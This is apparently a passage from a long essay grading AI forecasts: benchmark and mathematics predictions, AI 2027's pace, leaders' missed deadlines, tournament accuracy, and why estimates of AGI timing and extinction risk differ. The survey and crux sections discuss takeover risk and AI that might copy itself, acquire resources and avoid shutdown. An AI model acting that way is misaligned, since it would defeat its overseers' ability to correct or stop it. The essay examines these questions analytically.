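Todd says the forecasts were low because nobody knew in early 2025 whether the faster progress since 2024 would last. Todd often picked a number halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new trend continued. The panel seems to have made a similar mistake a year later. Todd also underestimated how quickly a low score can rise. On a steady exponential trend, going from 2% to 4% takes as long as going from 10% to 20%.

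The general conclusion is better supported than the ranking of groups. Todd had only five formal forecasts to score; three fell within the stated range and two were much too low. FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro and METR's tasks all test the same models on mathematics and code, so one burst of progress counts as several misses. Todd also chose the questions and graded his own forecasts along with everyone else's. Company leaders mostly weren't answering the panel's questions. If something they promised in six months takes 18, they were off by a factor of three, which is more than a little too optimistic.

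Scoring forecasts before their deadlines also overcounts the ones that were too slow. If someone says that models will reach 75% by 2030, events in 2026 can show that this was too slow, but nobody can show that it was too fast until 2030. For example, Todd's own forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies' revenue by the end of 2026 looks too high, but it hadn't failed yet in October.

Forecasters did better in a survey about the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives their median for FrontierMath as 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They were 13 points too low on a test of simple computer use and 20 points too low on a hacking test. But the FrontierMath forecast was probably accurate largely because of when people answered. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* separates people who answered before OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024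 from those who answered later. The early group's median for the end of 2025 was below the 24% o3 had already scored.

### Mathematics

Forecasters were furthest off on mathematics. AI researchers surveyed by AI Impacts in December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions that the Clay Mathematics Institute chose in 2000. People had solved only one of them.

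The researchers' date was about 28 years too late. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to one of the remaining six problems, the Navier–Stokes problem about how fluids move, and said that AI had produced it. The work reportedly took as many as 10,000 AI agents (Klainerman, *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, 2026). In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis, which came from work with the company's AI, Claude (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). The proof is in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day after several independent checks (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

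Other forecasters came closer but still expected slower progress than occurred. In 2025 the median LEAP expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Problem by 2040, and a quarter of the experts gave less than 30%. Todd put the chance of a solution by the end of 2027 at 7%. In mid-2026 the median on Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) was December 2035, though only 17 people had answered. That question also requires the AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof, so the forecast includes time for publication. Todd names Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, as one of the few who predicted the progress in mathematics, a forecast that Gary Marcus called "pure fantasy" in 2025.

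The survey's definition of "feasible" makes the forecast error slightly larger. In the 2023 round, Grace and colleagues counted a task as feasible once one of the best-resourced labs could do it in under a year if it chose to. If the 2024 round kept this wording, the milestone came some time before the proofs.

The 2023 respondents expected AI to solve a problem that had defeated human mathematicians in 27 years, by 2050. This was the longest wait for any of the 39 tasks. They expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning machines that do everything better than human workers, three years earlier, in 2047. That was a sensible order to expect, but AI solved the problem first, while still failing at some things that most people can do.

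This makes it hard to know what the forecasting error implies about AGI. Researchers may have underestimated AI in general, or mainly in mathematics. A computer can check a proof, and Greenblatt found that AI was also much further ahead on software tasks that are easy to check than on others. If the proofs came early mainly because proofs are easy to check, they are weaker evidence of when AI will manage a hospital or run a business.

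### Grading *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project filled *AI 2027* with dated predictions so that people could later grade it. For each numerical prediction, the group estimates how fast reality is moving compared with the scenario. If AI takes twelve months to make the progress that the scenario shows in six, the pace is 0.5. An event that the scenario puts *m* months after its start should then really arrive after

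$$\frac{m}{\text{pace}}$$

months. At a pace of 0.65, an event two years into the scenario takes about 37 months.

In February 2026, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* estimated that AI progress was moving at about 65% of the pace AI 2027 had predicted. The group sorted 15 predictions into categories and averaged across them, which gave 58% to 66% depending on the kind of average. It did this so that the seven predictions about computing power wouldn't dominate, because it is less sure what AI can do with a given amount of computing power than how much there will be. That is reasonable, but counting each prediction equally gives a much higher result, with a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

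By August the group's estimate had risen to 70–90% of the scenario's pace. At those speeds, an event two years into the scenario would take 27 to 34 months. The two estimates cover slightly different predictions, because by August the group had dropped some old ones. These included the benchmark forecasts for mid-2025, such as a score of 85% on a software test called SWE-bench Verified, where progress had been surprisingly slow.

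The grade also depends on how much AI was speeding up programmers when the scenario came out. The authors now think their estimate for early 2025 was too high, which makes later figures look further behind. In a comment on the grading, AI Futures Project says this is arguably unfair because the speed-up did grow significantly during 2025. Revenue is ahead of the scenario, which gave the largest AI company annualized revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, and Anthropic's was around $65 billion.

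Most of the predictions without numbers held up in the first grading, including that AI agents would be impressive but unreliable. The scenario put the leading company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the real lead among American companies was two months at most. There was also no sign by August that the Chinese government had merged the country's AI projects, as it does in the scenario.

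The scenario was based on the year its authors considered most likely, and their median estimates were later, so a pace below 100% doesn't mean they were too optimistic overall. Todd counts the scenario among the most accurate forecasts of the period.

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra forecast when developers would be able to afford the computing power for AI that could transform the economy. The forecast failed mainly because of one bad input. A reader of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quotes a retrospective which found that Cotra was close on how much companies would spend and what computing would cost. But Cotra assumed that better methods would make training about 30% more efficient each year, when the real figure was around 200%. A tenfold gain takes almost nine years at 30% a year and about two years at 200%.

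### Deadlines that company leaders missed

In March 2025 Dario Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months. *2025 in AI predictions* grades this as false "in the relevant sense", meaning that counting lines isn't enough, since a short script can produce endless lines that nobody uses. A reader thought Amodei probably did mean lines of code, but linked to an evaluation that found the prediction had failed by that measure too, even at Anthropic.

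AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an anonymous site, had settled five of the 11 predictions on its list by September 2026. It marks four as missed:

- Amodei's prediction about code
- Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025
- Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025
- Geoffrey Hinton's that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021

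The one prediction that came true was a gold medal for AI at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. One in five is a poor record, but the site picks the most attention-grabbing predictions it can find, and these are probably less accurate than average.

Grading a vague prediction is partly a matter of judgment. The site counts Altman's prediction as a failure, while the AI Futures Project graded its own statement that AI in 2025 would "function more like employees" as fairly accurate. Musk's claim is similarly hard to grade, and in January 2026 he repeated it with a new deadline of 2026 or 2027. Executives make more accurate predictions about products they control. Altman promised GPT-5 for the summer of 2025, and it came out on time, though Intelligibberish's *AI Predictions Six Months Later* (2026) lists it as "Shipped (badly)".

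The failed predictions are mostly about AI replacing people or surpassing them at everything, while the abilities that arrived earlier than predicted are narrow and easy to test. An analyst at Open Philanthropy found a similar split in an earlier Metaculus tournament, where forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and, to a lesser extent, overestimated economic indicators. Todd notes that most forecasters were right to expect little effect on GDP and employment so far. Even forecasts of particular abilities haven't always underestimated progress. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked AI Impacts' 2016 survey after about six years and judged the researchers' forecasts for 32 milestones "just right" overall.

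### Accuracy and risk estimates in the 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament can be used to check whether the best forecasters are also the most worried about AI. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 questions, out of 172, that were resolved first, on subjects from nuclear weapons to carbon capture. Four AI results surprised both groups of participants. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to those results.

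| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold medal by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

On each of the four questions, the experts gave the actual outcome two to four times the probability that superforecasters did. The questions are far from independent, since the same advances in language models raised all four results. If they amount to a single surprise, the combined ratio is only between two and four. The ratios would multiply to about 65, which would be strong evidence that the experts understood AI better, only if the questions were independent.

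Both groups of forecasters overestimated progress in some technologies. They expected green hydrogen to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was, and machines to be removing over thirty times more carbon dioxide from the air than they were. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. They did far better than educated members of the public, but the typical forecaster didn't beat two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but still didn't clearly beat extending the trend.

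The institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on short-term questions and their estimates of any of several long-term risks. This weakens one argument for the tournament's lowest estimates of the risk of extinction from AI. Those estimates came from the people who best predicted other participants' answers, but the people who best predicted events did not give especially low estimates. The finding doesn't support the high estimates either. More of the tournament's questions are due to be resolved in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom says that AGI exists.

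### From short-term scores to AGI and catastrophe

The record is good evidence that AI's measurable abilities have recently improved faster than most forecasters expected, but weaker evidence about when AGI will arrive. Suppose that in 2025 someone expected AI to master a hard benchmark in 2030 and AGI to arrive in 2050, but AI mastered the benchmark in 2026. If they still think getting from the benchmark to AGI will take twenty years, their new date is 2046. If they conclude that all progress will be five times faster than they expected, it is 2030. They can't choose between these dates from the benchmark result alone, because the choice depends on how much of the work of reaching AGI resembles the benchmark.

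Scores say almost nothing about the chance of a catastrophe. Even in *AI 2027*, the numbers for benchmarks and revenue are easy to grade, but as a reader of the grading pointed out, the claims about whether AI is aligned are not, at least until something goes badly wrong. The probability of a catastrophe that can happen only once raises a further problem, which a common scoring rule, the Brier score, makes clear. For a forecast *p* it is

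$$(p - o)^2$$

where *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Here are the scores for one forecaster who gives a catastrophe a 5% chance and another who gives it 30%.

| Forecast | Score if there is no catastrophe | Score if there is one | Average score if the true chance is 5% | Average score if the true chance is 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 0.0475 | 0.2725 |
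| 30% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.11 | 0.21 |

On average, the rule gives the better score to the forecaster whose number is right, but a single outcome can favor the wrong one. If the true chance of catastrophe is 30%, there is still a 70% chance that none happens, and then the 5% forecaster gets the better score. That outcome is also only weak evidence about which forecaster is right. Someone who started out thinking that the two were equally likely to be right should afterwards give the 5% forecaster a 58% chance (0.95 / (0.95 + 0.70)).

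Twenty independent events of the same kind would usually be enough to show whether a forecaster who says 5% or one who says 30% is right. The 5% forecaster expects one of the events to happen and the 30% forecaster expects six. The 30% forecaster gets the better Brier score if at least four happen. The right forecaster would get the better score 98% of the time if the true chance were 5%, and 89% of the time if it were 30%. Human extinction can happen only once, so nobody will ever have such a record for it.

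Forecasts with short deadlines are slightly easier to check, because people learn the outcome sooner. Paul Christiano gives even odds of an AI takeover within roughly the next three years if developers build AI as quickly as they can. If they do and there is no takeover by the end of 2029, that will count somewhat against his forecast. If they slow down, as he wants them to, nobody will be able to score it.

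## Why the estimates differ

Explaining why AGI forecasts disagree requires comparing the questions people answered and who those people were. An empty cell below means the source gives no figure or sets no condition.

| Who | When | Milestone | Condition | Median year | Risk event | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts respondents | October 2023 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | No major disruption to science (date only) | 2047 | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment from AI, at any time | 5% |
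| AI Impacts respondents | October 2023 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | | 2116 | | |
| Tournament superforecasters | 2022 | One system passes four tests | | 2060 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| Tournament AI experts | 2022 | One system passes four tests | | 2046 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 3% |
| LEAP experts | April–June 2026 | AI beats the 90th-percentile professional in every desk job | Panel agrees before 2100 (date); slow or rapid progress to 2030 (risk) | 2050 | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people, by 2100 | 2% if slow, 10% if rapid |
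| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Same as LEAP experts | Panel agrees before 2100 | 2047 | | |
| Metaculus forecasters | 2026 | One system passes four tests, including robotics | AGI arrives (risk only) | 2030 | Humans extinct five years after AGI | 1% |
| Summit guests | February 2026 | AI can do over 90% of job roles | | 2033 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause, by 2100 | 25% |
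| Carlsmith | 2021 | APS systems | | | Power-seeking AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2070 | 5%, later over 10% |
| Kokotajlo | April 2026 | AI matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | | 2029 | | |
| Christiano | November 2026 | | Developers build AI as quickly as possible | | AI takeover within three years | About 50% |
| Legg | November 2026 | Minimal AGI | | 2027 or earlier | | |
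| Erdil | November 2026 | Full automation | | 2040 | | |

Most pairs of estimates differ in more than one respect. For instance, Christiano's 50% and the superforecasters' 0.38% are for different events over different periods, and were made on different assumptions, four years apart.

### Five causes of difference

Two estimates can differ because of how the milestone is defined, what condition is attached, how the question is formatted, who answers it, or when they answer. The effect of one cause is easier to see in a case where the other four are roughly the same.

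| Cause | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Lifland's medians for Automated Coder and TED-AI, January 2026 | Early 2032 and January 2035 |
| Condition | LEAP experts' risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100, if progress to 2030 is slow or rapid | 2% and 10% |
| Question format | AI Impacts respondents who supplied years or probabilities, 2023 | 2040 and 2057 |
| Who was asked | Tournament superforecasters' and AI experts' risk of extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% and 3% |
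| When | AI Impacts' date for HLMI in 2022 and 2023 | 2060 and 2047 |

The effect of question format is the easiest to measure, because AI Impacts randomly assigned people to a format. LEAP asked panelists what share of the panel would choose each scenario, which may also have distorted answers, but every panelist got the same version, so nobody knows by how much. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* recommends asking for the probability directly. If LEAP had given each version to half the panel, it could also have measured the effect.

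The AI Futures Project's record of Lifland's medians shows how definitions affect estimates, because it compares one person's medians for two milestones on the same date. The three-year difference between them reflects Lifland's expectation that AI will speed up its own development once it can code. Someone who expects no such feedback would put the two milestones further apart.

The definitions of AI Impacts' two milestones describe almost the same thing, so they do not easily explain the 69-year gap between the estimates. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts, suggests that respondents may have imagined people keeping a few jobs, such as the priesthood, but the survey told them to ignore work in which being human is an advantage. The review adds that respondents saw about an even chance of an intelligence explosion after HLMI, which makes the gap even harder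 to explain.

Grace and colleagues used a third method to estimate a date. They asked researchers how much of the progress needed for human-level performance their own area had made since they started working in it, then extrapolated from that rate. The median was 19 years, close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 for full automation. The method covers single areas of AI and assumes no acceleration, but the result suggests that the 2116 date for full automation is the outlier.

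LEAP's experts estimated the risk under both slow and rapid progress, so the fivefold difference comes from the assumed speed. The Forecasting Research Institute found the same ratio for 2050, with medians of 1% for slow progress and 5% for rapid progress. Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that fast progress is more dangerous because it leaves less time for policy and society to adapt. These estimates reflect the panelists' beliefs about the effect of speed, and they could all be wrong.

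The effect of who answers is harder to isolate. In the tournament, the AI experts' median date was 14 years earlier than the superforecasters'. On LEAP, the superforecasters' dates are slightly earlier, but LEAP recruits different experts from the tournament's, so this doesn't show that the two groups have converged. LEAP's superforecasters also give a 70% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage, compared with the experts' 62% and the public's 35%. This shows that superforecasters can expect AI to do serious harm and still think extinction very unlikely.

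The effect of time on the estimates is fairly clear in the AI Impacts surveys, which kept nearly the same questions. Forecasts can also change within months. In February 2026, according to 80,000 Hours, Metaculus forecasters gave a 50% chance that general AI would arrive by 2033. Late that year, they gave the same chance that it would arrive by April 2030.

Between separate surveys, the definition and the respondents nearly always change together, because each organization writes its own question and chooses whom to ask.

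### Bringing LEAP's 2050 and the summit's 2033 together

LEAP's experts and the summit's guests gave their estimates about two months apart, but their medians differ by 17 years. To compare them, both should be adjusted to give the year by which there is an even chance that AI could do over 90% of desk jobs at the level of an ordinary worker. Some of the adjustments are based on evidence, while others are guesses.

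| Adjustment | LEAP | Summit | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2050 | 2033 | 17 years |
| Remove LEAP's condition that the panel agrees before 2100 | 2057 | 2033 | 24 years |
| Remove physical work from the summit's definition | 2057 | 2031 | 26 years |
| Count from when AI could do the work, not from when it is on sale and a panel agrees | 2054 | 2031 | 23 years |
| Lower LEAP's standard from strong professionals in every desk job | 2048 | 2031 | 17 years |

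Both adjustments widen the gap. The first converts LEAP's conditional median into an overall one. The second uses the midpoint of one summit guest's remark that computer work alone would bring the date forward by one to three years.

The other two adjustments are assumptions. Three years seems a reasonable allowance for a company to release the system and for a panel to reach agreement about it. The six years for a lower standard is the top of Legg's range for the time between minimal and full AGI. The gap returns to 17 years only by coincidence, and different assumptions would give a different answer.

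The cost rules should widen the gap a little more, since the Forecasting Research Institute lets AI cost five times as much as a person, while the summit required it to be cheaper. Timing doesn't explain the gap either. LEAP's panelists answered later, after some forecasters had already moved their dates earlier. For example, the AI Futures Project had just moved its medians for coding more than a year earlier.

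Cotra makes a more generous allowance for definitions, saying that changing them can as much as triple the wait. Tripling the summit's seven-year wait gives 2047, still ten years before LEAP's overall date of 2057. On these assumptions, different beliefs about AI account for between ten and 17 years of the gap.

Those beliefs might concern only the last stretch of progress. LEAP's experts expect AI to do a day's programming reliably by 2030, and might agree with the summit's guests about when it will handle most desk jobs. If they expect the last few occupations to remain beyond AI for decades, lowering the standard would move their date earlier by far more than six years. The two groups would then disagree mainly about how long AI will take to go from doing most jobs to doing all of them. The simplest way to find out would be to ask LEAP's panel the summit's question, which nobody has done.

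Some people who don't work on existential risk also give early dates. In the same month as the summit, Metaculus forecasters gave the same median, 2033, for a milestone that includes robotics. 80,000 Hours suspects that these forecasters are unusually interested in AI, so both groups may be selected for that interest.

### AI as a tool or an agent

In a 2025 survey, Severin Field looked for the beliefs behind disagreement about AI risk. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, and also sent the survey to doctoral students and the fellows of an AI safety program in Cambridge. About 10% replied. The 111 respondents rated how well they knew four terms from machine learning and four from AI safety, then how much they agreed with nine statements. Field had based the statements on objections raised in 42 interviews with AI researchers. The survey defined AGI as AI that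 is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

Respondents who thought future AIs will be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. Field calls this the "AI as a controllable tool" view. Those who expected advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation and control were more likely to think technical researchers should worry about catastrophe. Field calls this the "AI as an uncontrollable agent" view. Respondents with the "controllable tool" view also wanted AGI sooner.

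Average agreement on Field's five-point scale shows where the professions differ.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AI | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |

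Safety researchers are only slightly more likely than the others to expect AI to have dangerous drives. They differ from the others far more on whether people could switch such an AI off and whether it will arrive soon.

The two views also overlap more than their names suggest. Of the whole sample, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% that those risks are overstated. If the same people answered both questions, at least 20% agreed with both statements (77 + 43 − 100).

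Respondents who were more familiar with AI safety tended to be more concerned. Among those who knew the term "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI more capable than its supervisors), 15% thought we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of those who knew it less well. The correlation between knowing the term "instrumental convergence" and calling the risks overstated was −0.23. Field's conclusion calls the link between unfamiliarity and low concern strong, but a correlation of that size accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers. The ten or so safety researchers, who know the terms and worry most, could account for much of the correlation. Field's abstract also exaggerates the lack of knowledge by reporting that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, when 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well.

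Field acknowledges that people already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to reply, and only 87 respondents reached the last third of the survey. The paper reports no probabilities, although its title includes "P(doom)", so it can help explain why someone dismisses the risk, but not why one worried person estimates 10% and another 60%.

### Eight weeks of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute tried to find the sources of disagreement by having worried and unworried forecasters work together in April and May 2023 (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*). It recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the 2022 tournament. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well, and the organizers expected them to put the risk above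 10%.

The sceptics read introductory material on AI risk and questioned experts from Google DeepMind and elsewhere. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, and the two had to summarize each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

They forecast the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100. This means either human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy below $1 trillion a year. A takeover that left billions of people alive and the economy running wouldn't count.

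| Median forecast | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills over 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI exceeds people in over 95% of economically relevant cognitive fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
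| AI causes extinction, halves the population or makes life very bad, within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

Almost all of the five-point narrowing came from the concerned group, and little of it resulted from argument. Six of the group's members lowered their forecasts. Three of them said that after GPT-4 came out, governments and the public responded to AI better than expected. One moved some probability from catastrophe to takeover, which reflects little or no reduction in worry.

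The participants and organizers proposed about 250 "cruxes", questions that would mostly be settled by 2030 and whose answers should change people's long-term forecasts. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics generally distrusted theoretical arguments for such dangers but would take a demonstration seriously. The concerned group would worry less if years of progress passed without one.

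The organizers estimated that the answer to this question would, on average, shrink the gap between a typical pair of opponents by about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. Answers on other popular topics, such as AI's short-term economic effects, were expected to narrow it less. The concerned group tended to care most about questions on alignment research, and the sceptics about questions on lethal technology and AI that seeks power.

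The 5% is small because the project found no short-term question on which the two sides made very different predictions and would also change their minds much if they were wrong. It doesn't show that evidence wouldn't change anyone's mind, because evidence can move both sides without narrowing the average gap between them. Suppose two people both give a discovery a 50% chance. The worried one would put the risk at 30% if it happened and 10% if it didn't, and so says 20% today. The sceptic would say 2% or 0%, and so says 1% today. The gap between them will be either 28 points or 10, which averages 19, the same as today. If both sides think a discovery equally likely, and the worried person stays more worried either way, the average gap can't shrink, however much each would learn. It can shrink when the two sides expect different answers.

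### Missing knowledge or different starting points

One explanation for the remaining gap is that one side lacks relevant knowledge. After the 2022 tournament, Scott Alexander suggested that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about extinction and couldn't absorb them in a few months while also discussing dozens of other questions. Field's results also point to this explanation, as do the forecasts of Samotsvety, a group of very successful forecasters who know AI better than most superforecasters. In 2023 they gave AGI about a 28% chance by 2030, according to 80,000 Hours, while the tournament's superforecasters had given it a 25% chance by the late 2040s. But knowledge isn't the only difference between the groups, because Samotsvety answered after ChatGPT came out and its members had chosen to study AI.

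The structured debate is evidence against this explanation. The sceptics did the reading, spent more time than their opponents and could summarize the case for worry well, but their median forecast rose by only 0.02 percentage points. Missing knowledge could still matter if people gain it from years of working with AI rather than 80 hours of reading. The concerned side could also be missing knowledge. One concerned participant lowered their forecast after learning more about how often other species died out once humans arrived, and Field's safety researchers knew slightly less about machine learning than the other respondents.

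The other explanation is that the two sides start from different views of how fast the world changes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes the sceptics as assuming that change is usually slow, which makes a sudden extinction unlikely. The concerned group reasoned from the fact that more intelligent species have often been fatal for others when they arrived, as humans were for large mammals on most continents. This explanation fits the forecasts well, because both sides were about equally sure that AI would surpass people at most cognitive work this century, but their dates for AI displacing humans as the main force in the world were 405 years apart.

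The institute also found that the concerned group put more trust in arguments with many steps. One reader of the results objected that this is a difference in worldview only if the group reasons that way about other subjects too, and that making an exception for AI could be special pleading. Another thought the difference came from the positions themselves, because sceptics can point to the lack of precedent, while anyone who predicts a break with the past has to explain how it would happen. The first reader accepted this but thought it didn't help the concerned side, since long arguments about the future are usually wrong and this one had not persuaded people with excellent forecasting records.

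Those records come from short-term questions, which stayed open for an average of 214 days in one project that Rosenberg and colleagues cite. Assuming that the world will stay much the same works very well over seven months, but it could fail badly over 77 years.

The second explanation fits the debate better, because arguments changed people's views very little, while events changed the views of at least three people. But the two explanations overlap, because a person's sense of how fast things change depends partly on what they know. Someone who has watched AI research speed up from the inside may find rapid change easier to believe in.

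More knowledge wouldn't settle every disagreement. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper about debates on Lex Fridman's podcast, divides disagreements about AI risk into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. The institute's strict definition of catastrophe kept most moral questions out of its debate. Those questions matter more for estimates that include disempowerment, such as the summit's.
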